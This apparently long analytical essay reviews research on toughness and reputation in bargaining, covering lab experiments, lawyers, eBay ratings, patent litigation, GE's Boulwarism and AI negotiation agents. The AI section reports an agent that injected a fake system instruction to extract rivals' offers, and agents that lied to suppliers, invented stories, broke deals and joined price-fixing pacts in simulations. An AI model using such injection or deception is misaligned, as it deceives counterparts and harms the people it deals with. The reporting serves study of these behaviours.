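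Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2004), in *Do You a Favor?*, report the same pattern, and add that sellers who faced ambitious buyers were less satisfied and less willing to do those buyers a favour. Ambition is a mild form of toughness. These buyers lost some goodwill without threatening or deceiving anyone, even in price-only bargaining, where toughness works best.

Lost goodwill matters more when the other party still has work to do after the deal. The bicycle seller loses little if the buyer leaves annoyed. But if a homeowner's agent beats down a painter's price, the painter still has to paint the house, and an annoyed painter can use cheaper paint.

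Hart and Schweitzer (2020), in *Getting to less*, measured this kind of loss. They recruited 211 people to count letters in strings of text for an employer, who was really an assistant following a script. For half the workers, the employer opened at 150 points and moved up to 250 if the worker kept bargaining. For the others, the employer announced a fixed wage of 250 points. The workers could then count for up to seven minutes and stop at any time. Each correct string supposedly earned the employer 5 points, but the worker's pay did not depend on it.

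Workers who had bargained completed 24.7 strings correctly, compared with 34.2 for workers on the fixed wage. A few had settled for less than 250, so bargaining saved the employer about 8 points per worker in wages, but the lost work was worth about 48 points. In another study, with 162 people, the task was to write short essays, and those who had bargained wrote 96 words on average, compared with 133 for those who had not.

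This compares bargaining with not bargaining, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of toughness. In one sense, the employer who would not negotiate was firmer, and got more work. The wage was also decent, since participants in the essay study had expected about 250 points before they started. So the result fits the idea that a firm, reasonable price does less damage than a low opening offer followed by concessions. Hart and Schweitzer did not test a fixed wage of 150, which workers might well have resented.

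They attribute the drop in effort to a sense of conflict, since people who had bargained were more likely to see the employer as a competitor. However, participants answered the questions about how they saw the employer after they had finished working, so some may have been justifying their lack of effort.

Hart and Schweitzer also review experiments that compare harsh and mild tactics more directly. Negotiators who faced an angry counterpart trusted that person less afterwards and were more likely to abandon the agreement when a competing offer came along. "Exploding" offers, which expire after a short time, made recipients less generous in a later game. A principal whose agent bargains hard may therefore gain less than the agreed price suggests, particularly if the counterpart still has work to do or could back out.

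### How closely reputation follows conduct

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what people knew about each other. Anderson and Shirako (2007), in *The Origins of Reputation*, instead tracked reputations as they formed among MBA students in negotiation classes. In their first study, 80 students did four exercises over four weeks, with a randomly assigned partner each time. After each exercise, they privately rated how cooperative and trustworthy their partner had been. At the end, they named the classmates they considered most trustworthy, most gentle-hearted or most desirable as an ally.

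Students whose partners had rated them as more cooperative got more nominations, but the correlation was only 0.29, so conduct accounted for about 8% of the differences in reputation. Conduct in any single week did not reliably predict reputation. The share of the value a student took was unrelated to reputation, with a correlation of −0.04, so students who regularly took more than half were no less likely to be named as trustworthy.

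The instructors posted every result on a whiteboard, which gave reputations a good chance to form. But students behaved so differently from week to week that their classmates had little consistent conduct to observe. Classmates also paid more attention to some students than to others. In a second class of 39, the students who were best known to their classmates on the first day received more nominations at the end, for both selfishness and cooperativeness.

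A third study, with another 39 students, combined the two measures. Well-known students gained reputations that matched their behavior, whether selfish or cooperative. If the published coefficients are in standard deviations, as they appear to be, behavior had almost no effect on the reputation for selfishness of a student who was one standard deviation less well known than average.

Bad reputations also spread further by word of mouth. Hearsay accounted for about a quarter of the effect of a student's conduct on their reputation for cooperativeness, but nearly half of the effect on their reputation for selfishness. These proportions are rough because there were so few students. The study also grouped "most aggressive" and "most likely to stretch ethical boundaries" under the same heading, so it can't show whether people were gossiping about toughness or dishonesty.

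An AI agent that follows the same instructions in every sale should be more consistent than an MBA student, and one with millions of users will be as well known as the most prominent student in any class. Such an agent's reputation may therefore match its conduct more closely than a student's does. A few weeks of good behaviour may go unnoticed if few people have heard of the agent and the marketplace publishes no record.

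### When partners can't avoid a tough bargainer

None of these experiments let people choose a different counterpart after learning about the one they had. Fehr and Fischbacher's proposers had to deal with whichever responder they met, so a proposer facing someone who had refused 3 units could either offer more or risk getting nothing. Theory predicts the greatest reward for toughness in a setting close to this one. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen did give participants outside options, and found less imitation of stubborn types.

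Some evidence suggests that people would leave deceptive or ambitious counterparts if they could. When Boles and her colleagues asked participants how much they would like to deal with the same partner again, proposers gave deceptive responders 5.4 out of 9 and honest ones 6.8. In Lai's study, sellers were less willing to cooperate again with ambitious buyers. Both results are stated preferences, and people who dislike a counterpart may still return for a good price. But Anderson and Shirako cite two earlier studies that found that negotiators with good reputations find partners more easily.

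Losing relatively few partners would cancel the gain. Suppose a visible record of refusals raises the offers a responder receives from 3 units to 4, about as much as thresholds rose in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment. She is still worse off overall if the same record drives away more than one partner in four.

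## Field evidence from lawyers, online sellers, patent owners and employers

Lawyers often negotiate with the same opponents more than once, so they develop reputations outside experiments. Schneider (2002), in *Shattering Negotiation Myths*, asked lawyers how other lawyers negotiated and how effectively. According to INSEAD Knowledge, more than 700 lawyers in Chicago and Milwaukee replied, rating a colleague's character, techniques and goals. Schneider used these ratings to sort the colleagues into four clusters: true problem-solving, cautious problem-solving, ethical adversarial and unethical adversarial.

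### Lawyers as their opponents see them

The lawyers' counterparts considered 72% of the true problem-solvers effective and 75% of the unethical adversarial lawyers ineffective. The ethical adversarial cluster comes closest to bargainers who are both tough and honest. Schneider reports that adversarial negotiators seemed even less effective to other lawyers if they were also unethical. A clean reputation therefore appears to help lawyers who bargain hard, although "ethical" covers more than honesty.

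It is harder to tell whether toughness hurt the ethical adversarial lawyers, because the evidence mixes toughness with manner. Schneider found that lawyers regarded problem-solving as highly effective, and that ineffective negotiators tended to be stubborn, arrogant and egotistical. Stubbornness is close to toughness as defined here, but arrogance is about manner. Craver (2010) also combines the two, describing adversarial lawyers as moving psychologically against an opponent and aiming for one-sided results. A courteous lawyer who never conceded on price might well have been counted as a problem-solver.

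Schneider later became unhappy with such labels, including her own. Ten years after the survey, in *Teaching a New Negotiation Skills Paradigm*, she imagined a negotiator whom no single label fits. This negotiator is warm, asks about the other side's interests and finds useful trades, but takes the larger share and refuses to move on the delivery date. Schneider notes that many people assume an adversarial negotiator must be unpleasant and unethical, and suggests that the most effective negotiators may be friendly, ethical and very firm. This is her judgement as a teacher, and neither her survey nor Tinsley's experiments tested it.

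The survey also measured opinions of effectiveness, which may differ from what clients got. Suppose an injured woman would settle for $60,000 and the insurer would pay up to $100,000. One lawyer gets her $70,000 in an afternoon, while another would have got her $95,000 after three weeks of insults. The insurer's lawyer may call the first one more effective, because the meeting was pleasant and the insurer paid $30,000 less than its limit. The woman would probably prefer the second lawyer if she knew she could have received another $25,000.

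Opponents do have knowledge that helps them judge a lawyer. The insurer's lawyer knows that his client would have paid $100,000, which the woman will never find out, and he remembers cases that went to trial because of insults. But the ratings don't show how he weighed these things. If he disliked a colleague, he may have marked her down on everything, rating her both "arrogant" and "ineffective" whatever she achieved. A lawyer with a strong case may also find it easier to be pleasant, so the strength of her case could explain both her manner and her good results.

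Two comparisons suggest how the setting matters. Lawyers in Milwaukee rated a larger share of their cooperative peers as effective than lawyers in Chicago did. The researchers had expected this because reputations form more easily in a smaller group, although the two cities also differ in other ways. *What Family Lawyers are Really Doing When They Negotiate* (Schneider, 2006) found that family lawyers appeared more adversarial than other lawyers, even though their disputes involve continuing relationships. One possible reason is that it is the divorced parents, not their lawyers, who may have to cooperate for years after an angry settlement.

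### How eBay sellers punished complaints

The lawyers in Schneider's survey had little to fear from giving a colleague a bad rating, but on eBay in the mid-2000s, a buyer who rated a seller badly could expect a bad rating in return. The buyer paid first and then waited for the parcel, so the seller had most of the opportunities to cheat. Afterwards, each could rate the other positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published every rating immediately.

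Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels were advising eBay on how to improve its rating system when they analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007 for *Engineering Trust* (2012). Both sides left a rating in roughly 460,000 of these. Fewer than one seller in a thousand left a problematic rating (negative, neutral or later withdrawn) when the buyer's rating was positive, compared with 60% when the buyer's rating was problematic.

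A sale that goes wrong can annoy both parties, so this alone doesn't prove retaliation, but the order and timing of the ratings are stronger evidence. In over 85% of cases where both ratings were problematic, the seller rated second. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of a negative rating from the buyer, but took about three days if the buyer's rating had been positive. The two ratings were also much more closely correlated when the seller rated second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). If buyers and sellers were only describing the same sale, the order should have made little difference.

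Some sellers probably retaliated just because they were angry. But later buyers could see that a seller had retaliated, which could discourage them from complaining. Retaliating also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would remove a pair of ratings if both sides agreed to withdraw them. The seller could offer to withdraw his bad rating of the buyer if the buyer did the same for him.

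This mattered to buyers partly because about 65% of traders both bought and sold, and a trader's score combined the ratings from both roles. Many unhappy buyers therefore seem to have kept quiet. Two thirds of users with any ratings had a perfect record. In a 2008 study cited by Bolton and colleagues, Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. In sales where both sides left a rating, fewer than 2% of buyers left a problematic one. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest that perhaps one unhappy buyer in ten complained.

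When that many unhappy buyers stay silent, a seller's record is nearly useless. A seller who disappoints four buyers in ten would have less than a 1% chance of a spotless record after ten sales if every unhappy buyer complained, but a 66% chance if only one in ten did. At that same complaint rate, an honest seller who disappoints one buyer in twenty would have a 95% chance, so a new buyer would struggle to tell the two apart.

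Like Luo and Wolitzky's patient player, the sellers seldom retaliated unless provoked, so buyers could work out that keeping quiet was safe. But on eBay the provocation was often a truthful complaint, so the same kind of reputation discouraged buyers from being honest. The system rewarded aggression because it let sellers influence the evidence against them.

Bolton and colleagues show that retaliation was common and probably led to silence, but they don't show that sellers known for retaliating earned more than others. Sellers also gave up almost nothing by posting a rating, whereas a bargainer who walks away from a sale gives up money.

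They do mention one experiment on dividing a surplus, which Bolton and Ockenfels ran on eBay with experienced traders. Sellers who took an unfair share of the gains received significantly less feedback than those who shared equally. Buyers apparently responded to hard dealing by not leaving feedback, so it would not show up in the seller's record.

### Changing who writes the rating

Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies. One would hide each rating until both sides had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed, so that nobody could rate in response. The other would keep the public ratings but add private ones that only buyers could give. The researchers compared the two in a laboratory market where 192 students traded and sellers chose the quality of what they shipped. Sellers always received their money, so they had no honest reason to rate a buyer badly.

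Under eBay's existing rules, this market achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. Adding ratings by buyers raised the gains by 27%. Hiding the ratings raised them by 16%, though that increase could have been chance. The public scores also became more reliable. A seller with a score of 10 had about a 50% chance of shipping high quality under the old rules, and about 80% under either new system. Because only the rating system changed, this is good evidence that open, two-way ratings caused some of the harm. But no student could become known as a retaliator in this market, so the experiment may understate the problem on eBay.

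eBay adopted the second remedy in 2007. Buyers could now score a seller from one to five on four points, such as the accuracy of the description, and the seller saw only averages. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest average score in private still gave the same seller a positive public rating. Sellers retaliated against only 0.4% of them, compared with 47% of the buyers who gave that score and also left a negative rating in public. So sellers went on punishing open complaints, but buyers could complain without the seller knowing who had done it. In 2008 eBay went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

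Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them can reduce the number given, because traders can no longer encourage a good rating by giving one first. In the laboratory, it cut the share of sellers who left a rating from about 60% to 34%. RentACoder, a website for hiring programmers, made this change in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which suggests less reciprocation, but programmers also received fewer ratings. Average ratings hardly changed, so it is less clear that customers became more candid.

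When only buyers can leave feedback, they can use it to threaten sellers. Some eBay sellers complained that buyers blackmailed them with the threat of bad feedback. Bolton and colleagues treated this as a minor problem and left dishonest buyers out of their experiment. The problem could grow if software agents bargain for buyers, since an agent can easily write "refund $20 or I will leave one star" after every purchase. A marketplace that wants honest ratings has to protect reviewers from retaliation and sellers from extortion, and a simple one-way system does only the first.

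### Firms that sue departing inventors

A patent owner largely controls its litigation record, because it chooses whom to sue and court filings are public. In the 1980s Intel's chief executive reportedly ordered his general counsel to file two intellectual-property lawsuits every quarter, to discourage engineers from leaving with the company's technology. Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis (2009), in *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement*, describe this order and test whether a history of suing has this deterrent effect.

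Lawsuits are a convincing way to build a reputation partly because they are expensive. Agarwal and colleagues cite estimates that an American patent costs about $20,000 to obtain, while a patent dispute of average complexity costs $3 million to $5 million to litigate. Fighting eight such disputes a year to the end would cost $24 million to $40 million. That could still make sense for a chip company. In 1984, when National Semiconductor sued a start-up founded by former employees, its chief executive said that a new semiconductor technology might easily cost $60 million to develop.

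Agarwal and colleagues combined data on patent lawsuits in the American semiconductor industry with data on inventors who moved between firms from 1973 to 2003. They used patent citations to estimate how much knowledge an inventor carried to a new employer. A move normally leads the new employer to draw more on the old one's inventions. This effect was significantly smaller when the old employer had a record of suing, particularly if the new one was young, small or privately held. The reduction was about as large in California as elsewhere, although they had expected it to be smaller there because the state's engineers are known for sharing ideas across companies.

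This fits the theory fairly well. A start-up can't easily afford a long lawsuit and can't credibly threaten one of its own, so only one side has a reputation for toughness, which was also the most favourable case in the bargaining models. But the patent owner, like the chain store, only wants rivals to keep away. This evidence doesn't show that a litigious firm gets better terms from someone it needs a deal with, such as a supplier.

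The study doesn't establish that the lawsuits caused the whole difference. Firms that often sue may also guard their secrets more carefully in other ways. A start-up might also use an idea but avoid citing the patent, for fear of attracting the patent owner's attention, so the data would understate borrowing.

Ganco, Ziedonis and Agarwal (2013) found in *Job Hopping in the Shadow of Patent Enforcement* that inventors at litigious firms were less likely to move to another company in the industry, and that litigiousness also changed which inventors left. Any drop in the knowledge that spreads from these firms may therefore partly reflect who left, and not only how freely they used what they knew.

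The later study also suggests that the reputation can harm honest engineers. A quota of two lawsuits a quarter does not depend on how many engineers have actually taken anything, so even an engineer who plans to behave honestly has a reason to stay. Intel could benefit, but the engineer loses a better job and the start-up loses an employee. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a firm's lawsuits are justified, since the public record shows how often it sues but not how often it was right to. Direct competitors can also countersue, and some firms avoid this by passing their patents to companies that make no products and only enforce patents. This practice, known in the industry as patent privateering, also keeps the original owner's name off the lawsuit.

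### General Electric's one firm offer

General Electric tried to become known for both toughness and honesty. In 1946 it gave in after a crippling strike and later called the settlement a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, then urged a new policy, which became known as Boulwarism. GE asked its local managers what workers wanted, researched the cost, and put everything it was prepared to give into one offer. It then advertised the offer to employees and the public as fair and firm. GE would consider facts it had overlooked, but it would not improve the offer just because the union disagreed.

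GE considered this more honest than ordinary haggling, in which both sides open with demands they don't mean and settle on a compromise they both expected. It also thought haggling gave the union credit for concessions the company had always intended to make.

Kaufman's (1969) majority opinion for a federal appeals court in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* describes how the policy worked in 1960. GE was negotiating with its largest union, which represented about 70,000 of its 250,000 employees. GE revealed its offer at the end of August and publicised it the next day, although the union had asked for time to suggest changes. In late September, the union proposed moving some of the money for wages and other benefits into unemployment pay, at no extra cost to the company. GE's chief negotiator refused, saying that after telling employees the offer was final, "we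 would look ridiculous to change it at this late date".

The union went on strike in early October and capitulated about three weeks later, so toughness seems to have worked in the short run. One dispute isn't enough to tell how much GE's reputation contributed, especially since more than half of the workforce belonged to no union, about a hundred other unions and bargaining agents represented the rest of the unionised workers, and GE had many managers and supervisors who could work through a strike. The policy also kept GE from considering the rejected proposal, an integrative trade that might have made workers better off for the same money, because doing so would have damaged its reputation for firmness.

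In 1969 the court ruled that GE had bargained in bad faith, even though the two sides had reached agreement. Kaufman wrote that a company may open with its best offer and need not make concessions, but it may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with so much publicity about its firmness that it can no longer change its position. He compared GE to an employer who goes on a long vacation and leaves his negotiator with orders not to budge. Schelling had recommended almost exactly this arrangement as a way to make a demand credible, and the court treated it as a refusal to bargain.

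Judge Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, explained that by advertising that it never changed an offer, GE staked its "pride and reputation for truthfulness" on not changing this one. An honest seller's announcement is believable for the same reason, but Waterman thought that staking its reputation this way was one of the things that made GE's conduct unfair.

GE was less open about facts than about its intentions. It called the union's demands "astronomical" but refused to give figures. When the union asked what share of workers would have benefited from one of GE's proposals, GE answered, "Somewhere between zero and 100 per cent." It also gave several different reasons for starting the pension increases in January, including an incorrect claim about past contracts. The court ruled separately that withholding cost information was unlawful. It cited an earlier Supreme Court decision that an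 employer who claims it cannot afford a raise must be prepared to offer some proof. This standard is stricter than the one for American lawyers, who can often misstate what a client would accept.

The third judge, Friendly, agreed that GE should have supplied the cost information and that it had broken the law by bypassing the national union to negotiate with local branches. But he disagreed with the finding of overall bad faith. He pointed out that nobody had challenged the fairness of GE's offer, and that Congress had said the duty to bargain does not require anyone to concede anything. He feared that judging a company's attitude would draw the authorities into matters Congress had left to the two sides, and that this might hurt unions as much as employers.

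The ruling rests on a duty that American labour law imposes on employers and unions. A woman selling a bicycle and her agent have no such duty, so either can announce a final price and refuse to discuss it. Even with that duty in place, the court did not rule against GE until nine years after the strike, and by then the company had concluded two more contracts with the union.

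## Experiments with AI bargaining agents

In most experiments with AI bargaining agents, the two sides meet only once, whereas General Electric's union had bargained with the company before and knew what to expect. These experiments can show whether an agent gains by being warm or aggressive in one negotiation, but not whether it gains by being known for either. In a few other experiments, agents keep their identities from one negotiation to the next, so they can develop reputations.

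Some evidence from programs without language skills favours aggression. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes agents that Green and Plunkett trained in 2022 on records of eBay sales in which buyers could make offers. The agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models (text-generating programs like the one behind Muse) and purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models were more cautious and gained about as much as the people did.

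### Warm agents and ruthless ones

In February 2025 Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and their colleagues held a tournament for negotiating agents. More than 250 people wrote instructions for an agent, and the agents took part in over 180,000 negotiations. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. Every agent ran on the same small OpenAI model, now long out of date, and kept no memory between negotiations.

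The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own gain). By their estimates, raising warmth from 0 to 100 raised an agent's chance of a deal from about 55% to 73%. When agents reached a deal over several issues, the warmest earned about 3% less than the coldest, and the most dominant earned about 2% more than the least dominant. Warm agents still earned about a fifth more overall in these negotiations, because they closed more deals. In the chair sale, neither trait significantly changed how much money an agent got.

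One entrant called its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to make extreme demands, issue threats and lie. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away, so it struggled to claim value. But its instructions combined toughness, dishonesty and rudeness, so it's unclear which of them drove counterparts away. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport and then used what it had learned to get as much as it could. It did well at both closing deals and claiming value, much like the friendly but firm negotiator Schneider imagined.

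An agent called "Inject+Voss" succeeded with a more inventive form of dishonesty. It sent its counterparts a message that looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their offers from first to final, with a promise that their answers would be hidden from Inject+Voss. Many complied, and the agent was among the best in the tournament at claiming value, although its counterparts were among the least satisfied. This trick would be much less useful in a market where agents remembered it or warned each other.

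Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with a cold counterpart. This agrees with the models in which toughness helps only against someone who can't get a better deal elsewhere. Unlike Tinsley's novices, who had heard about their opponent in advance, agents in the tournament could judge a counterpart only by the conversation.

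### Aggressive instructions in a market for real goods

The agents in Project Deal traded things that people owned. Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. A Claude model briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agents should bargain. Anthropic then ran four copies of the market at the same time for a week. In the copy whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the other copies, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time.

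Some participants wanted an aggressive agent. One told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on sale prices. They also didn't significantly change a seller's chance of making a sale or the price a buyer paid.

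The choice of model made a clearer difference. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large, since the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals just as fair as people with Opus did.

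The result for aggressive instructions is uncertain. For buyers, the published p-value implies a 95% range from about $3 less per item to about $4.50 more, which includes the $2.45 that Opus saved its buyers. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who were aggressive may have differed in other ways from those who were friendly.

A one-week market among colleagues also can't show what a record of toughness would be worth over time. Agents began with no history and had little time to build one. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market especially competitive. The employees would also keep working together afterwards, so their own reputations were at stake. One of them, Mark, cared more about his than about a few dollars, and told the interviewer that "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler".

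The agents sometimes made false statements even when they had nothing to gain. One agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. A counterpart who noticed the falsehood might reasonably doubt the agent's other statements, such as a claim to have another buyer.

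### Capability, bargaining style and patience

Both models in Project Deal came from Anthropic, and the stronger one got better terms. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand.

Capability mainly affected how much value the two sides created. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. How the two sides split the value depended more on which company had made the model. When the same model played both sides, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model is highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it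 sold to other companies' models.

Patience had the strongest influence on the split. Both agents' instructions stated how quickly a deal would lose value for each side, and these figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split. This agrees with Abreu and Gul's prediction that patience determines the shares when stubborn bargainers are rare. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can tell her agent to bargain as if she were more patient than she is. The counterpart in their experiment took the stated figure as given, but a real counterpart would want evidence for it, such as a record of waiting.

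This may help explain why aggressive instructions had so little effect in Project Deal. An agent told to "negotiate hard" has to decide what that means, and the other side never sees the instruction. By contrast, a patience figure that both sides know changes what each should accept.

Agents may also be poor at judging when to be tough. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models took extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power. In Liang and Xu's experiment, agents nearly always reached agreement, but took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. The delay wasted between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus.

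Honesty may also vary between models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested two models in an auction where no bidder could gain by misstating what the item was worth to it. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. Such differences become part of the reputation that a model's users share if counterparts can recognise them.

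### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Researchers studied promise-breaking among AI agents before language models could negotiate well. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agents playing Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe and depend on alliances that nobody has to honour. The agents could agree on joint moves by exchanging structured proposals instead of ordinary sentences.

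Agents that could make agreements did better than agents that couldn't, but they were vulnerable to players who agreed to a plan and then made a different move. Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one, while others tried to harm the offender for the rest of the game. Both defences reduced the advantage of cheating, and punishment reduced it more.

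An agent is tough in the sense used here if it punishes a cheat when it could do better by pursuing its own plans, and in this case toughness supported honesty. But cheats are unusually easy to identify in Diplomacy because every player's moves become public at the end of the turn, whereas lies about a reservation value are seldom discovered. The agents also punished only conduct within the same game, and they carried no reputation into the next one.

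### Five agents that meet twenty times

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had the same five agents negotiate 20 times over different projects. The agents took turns proposing deals, each of which had to settle five issues. A deal passed if four of the five agents accepted it, and the negotiation failed if no deal passed within 15 rounds.

One agent was a saboteur that pretended to be an ordinary party but wanted every negotiation to fail. In the main version, two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, told to reject deals that were only slightly better than no deal. The other two were told to be pragmatic.

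Each agent kept a private trust score from 0 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5, and updated these scores after each negotiation. An agent carried only these scores into its next negotiation. The researchers compared three ways of computing the scores.

In the first, called the beta reputation system, the agent counts each party's good and bad acts. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is good, and raising a new, unexplained objection once the old one has been met is bad. A program converts the counts from each negotiation into proportions, so that each negotiation with any evidence adds one unit in total. It also reduces the weight of older evidence by 10% each time. Trust is (*good* + 1)/(*good* + *bad* + 2). After one negotiation with only good acts, a party's score is 2/3, or 0.67. After a second, it is 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. If the third has only bad acts, the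 score falls to 2.71/4.71, or 0.58.

The second method is a fixed rubric that measures obstruction, mostly by counting votes, and the third lets the agent choose its own criteria. In both, the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the party's mark for the latest negotiation.

Sarker and colleagues concentrated on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth negotiation, agents running on these models gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments in the main version. But this didn't reliably help them reach deals, as the agreement rates for the beta system show:

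| Model and honest agents | No scores | Scores only | Scores with advice | Random scores with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% | 55.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 46.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 33.5% |

The advice told agents, for example, that a deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that they shouldn't wait for a saboteur to change its mind. With one hard bargainer present, scores and advice together raised Grok agents' agreement rate by 23 percentage points compared with having no scores. Scores without advice never produced a significant improvement with either model, whichever method the agents used. Random scores with advice didn't either, so the gain required both accurate information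 and instructions for using it.

The benefit also depended on the model. The versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini that reason before answering reached agreement more than 94% of the time without any scores, which left little room for improvement. A marketplace that publishes agents' records may therefore help some agents a great deal and others hardly at all.

### Whether a firm agent looks like a saboteur

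Honest hard bargainers and saboteurs both refuse many offers, so the beta system is instructed not to count firmness, refusals or unmet demands against a party on their own. Under this system, a hard bargainer loses trust only if it also does something like contradict itself or break a commitment.

The rubric makes it harder to tell an agent that is holding out for better terms from one that wants no deal at all. A proposal fails if two agents refuse it, and if one of each kind does so, both get the same blame under the rubric's vote-counting measures. Only one of the rubric's five measures covers whether a party's votes fit its stated priorities, and the result depends on the assessor's judgement.

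With Gemini, honest agents did suffer from this. When Gemini agents using the rubric voted on a proposal from a party they distrusted, that party was the saboteur only 27% to 30% of the time. In most of the remaining votes, it was an honest hard bargainer. In every other combination of method and main model, the distrusted party was the saboteur in at least 69% of such votes. So a tough agent can keep a reputation for honesty, but this depends partly on whether the record distinguishes refusing an offer from acting in bad faith.

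Agents accepted offers less often from parties they distrusted. Among offers that beat the voter's no-deal payoff, agents accepted between 46% and 58% of those from parties they trusted, and between 19% and 42% of those from parties they distrusted. Some of this difference may be due to the offers themselves, since many of the distrusted proposers were saboteurs.

When agents chose their own criteria, they said they gave the most weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. They gave obstruction less than 5% of the weight. A firm agent that says what it wants and votes accordingly should do well on consistency but poorly on compromise.

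The audience mattered too. Using their own criteria with advice, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average trust score of 0.56, while its pragmatic agents gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took its constant refusals as a sign of reliability, whereas pragmatic agents took them as inflexibility. (The same parties always had the same roles, so the difference may partly reflect the interests of those parties.)

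Hard bargaining prevented many deals. In about 90% of the Gemini agents' failed negotiations with two hard bargainers and trust scores, one hard bargainer and the saboteur together blocked a proposal that was good enough for every honest party. That hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised that its own vote would decide the outcome in fewer than 1% of cases.

These experiments don't show whether the hard bargainers profited from their toughness, because Sarker and colleagues averaged the gains across all honest parties. Agents also couldn't choose their partners, so a distrusted agent could lose votes but not partners.

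### Lies in longer-running simulations

*SCARCE* (2026) examines groups of language-model agents that bid and bargain with each other during long coding projects. Some agents showed concern for their reputations by considering how others would later interpret their actions. But agents also privately told two others conflicting stories, often with invented details, to keep them from coordinating. An agent that cares about its reputation may be honest only when others can compare what it has told them.

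Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests models in a simulated vending-machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent spends a simulated year managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. Futurism reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled partly because it trusted its suppliers too much, in one case paying before it received an order specification.

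Other agents deceived the suppliers. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falsely told one supplier that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". Andon Labs had seen very similar behaviour from several earlier Claude models. A supplier can't easily check such a claim, so the agent risks little by making it.

In a test published in July 2026, three AI models ran competing simulated vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

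Retail Systems says that Opus 5 won only by lying and breaking deals. This may be true, but a more capable model might have won honestly too. A fair test would compare Opus 5 with the same model instructed to tell the truth. The deals Opus 5 broke were price-fixing pacts, so customers benefited when it undercut the agreed prices. An agent known for keeping its word to a cartel would help the other members but harm their customers.

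The competitors emailed each other under pseudonyms, so an agent could learn to distrust a rival that broke a promise but couldn't tell from the name which model that rival was.

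## What principals choose for their negotiators, and what AI developers permit

How an agent bargains depends on what its principal asks for and what its developer allows. Clients have long chosen how they want to be represented when they hire lawyers, and some deliberately pick a lawyer known for cooperating with the other side.

### Hiring a lawyer as a promise to cooperate

Gilson and Mnookin, in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994), explain this choice with a simple lawsuit. Able and Baker are fighting over $100, and each has some information that would hurt his own case. They exchange documents simultaneously, and each can hand over everything or hide the harmful part. If one hides documents, the other has to spend $15 to force some of them out.

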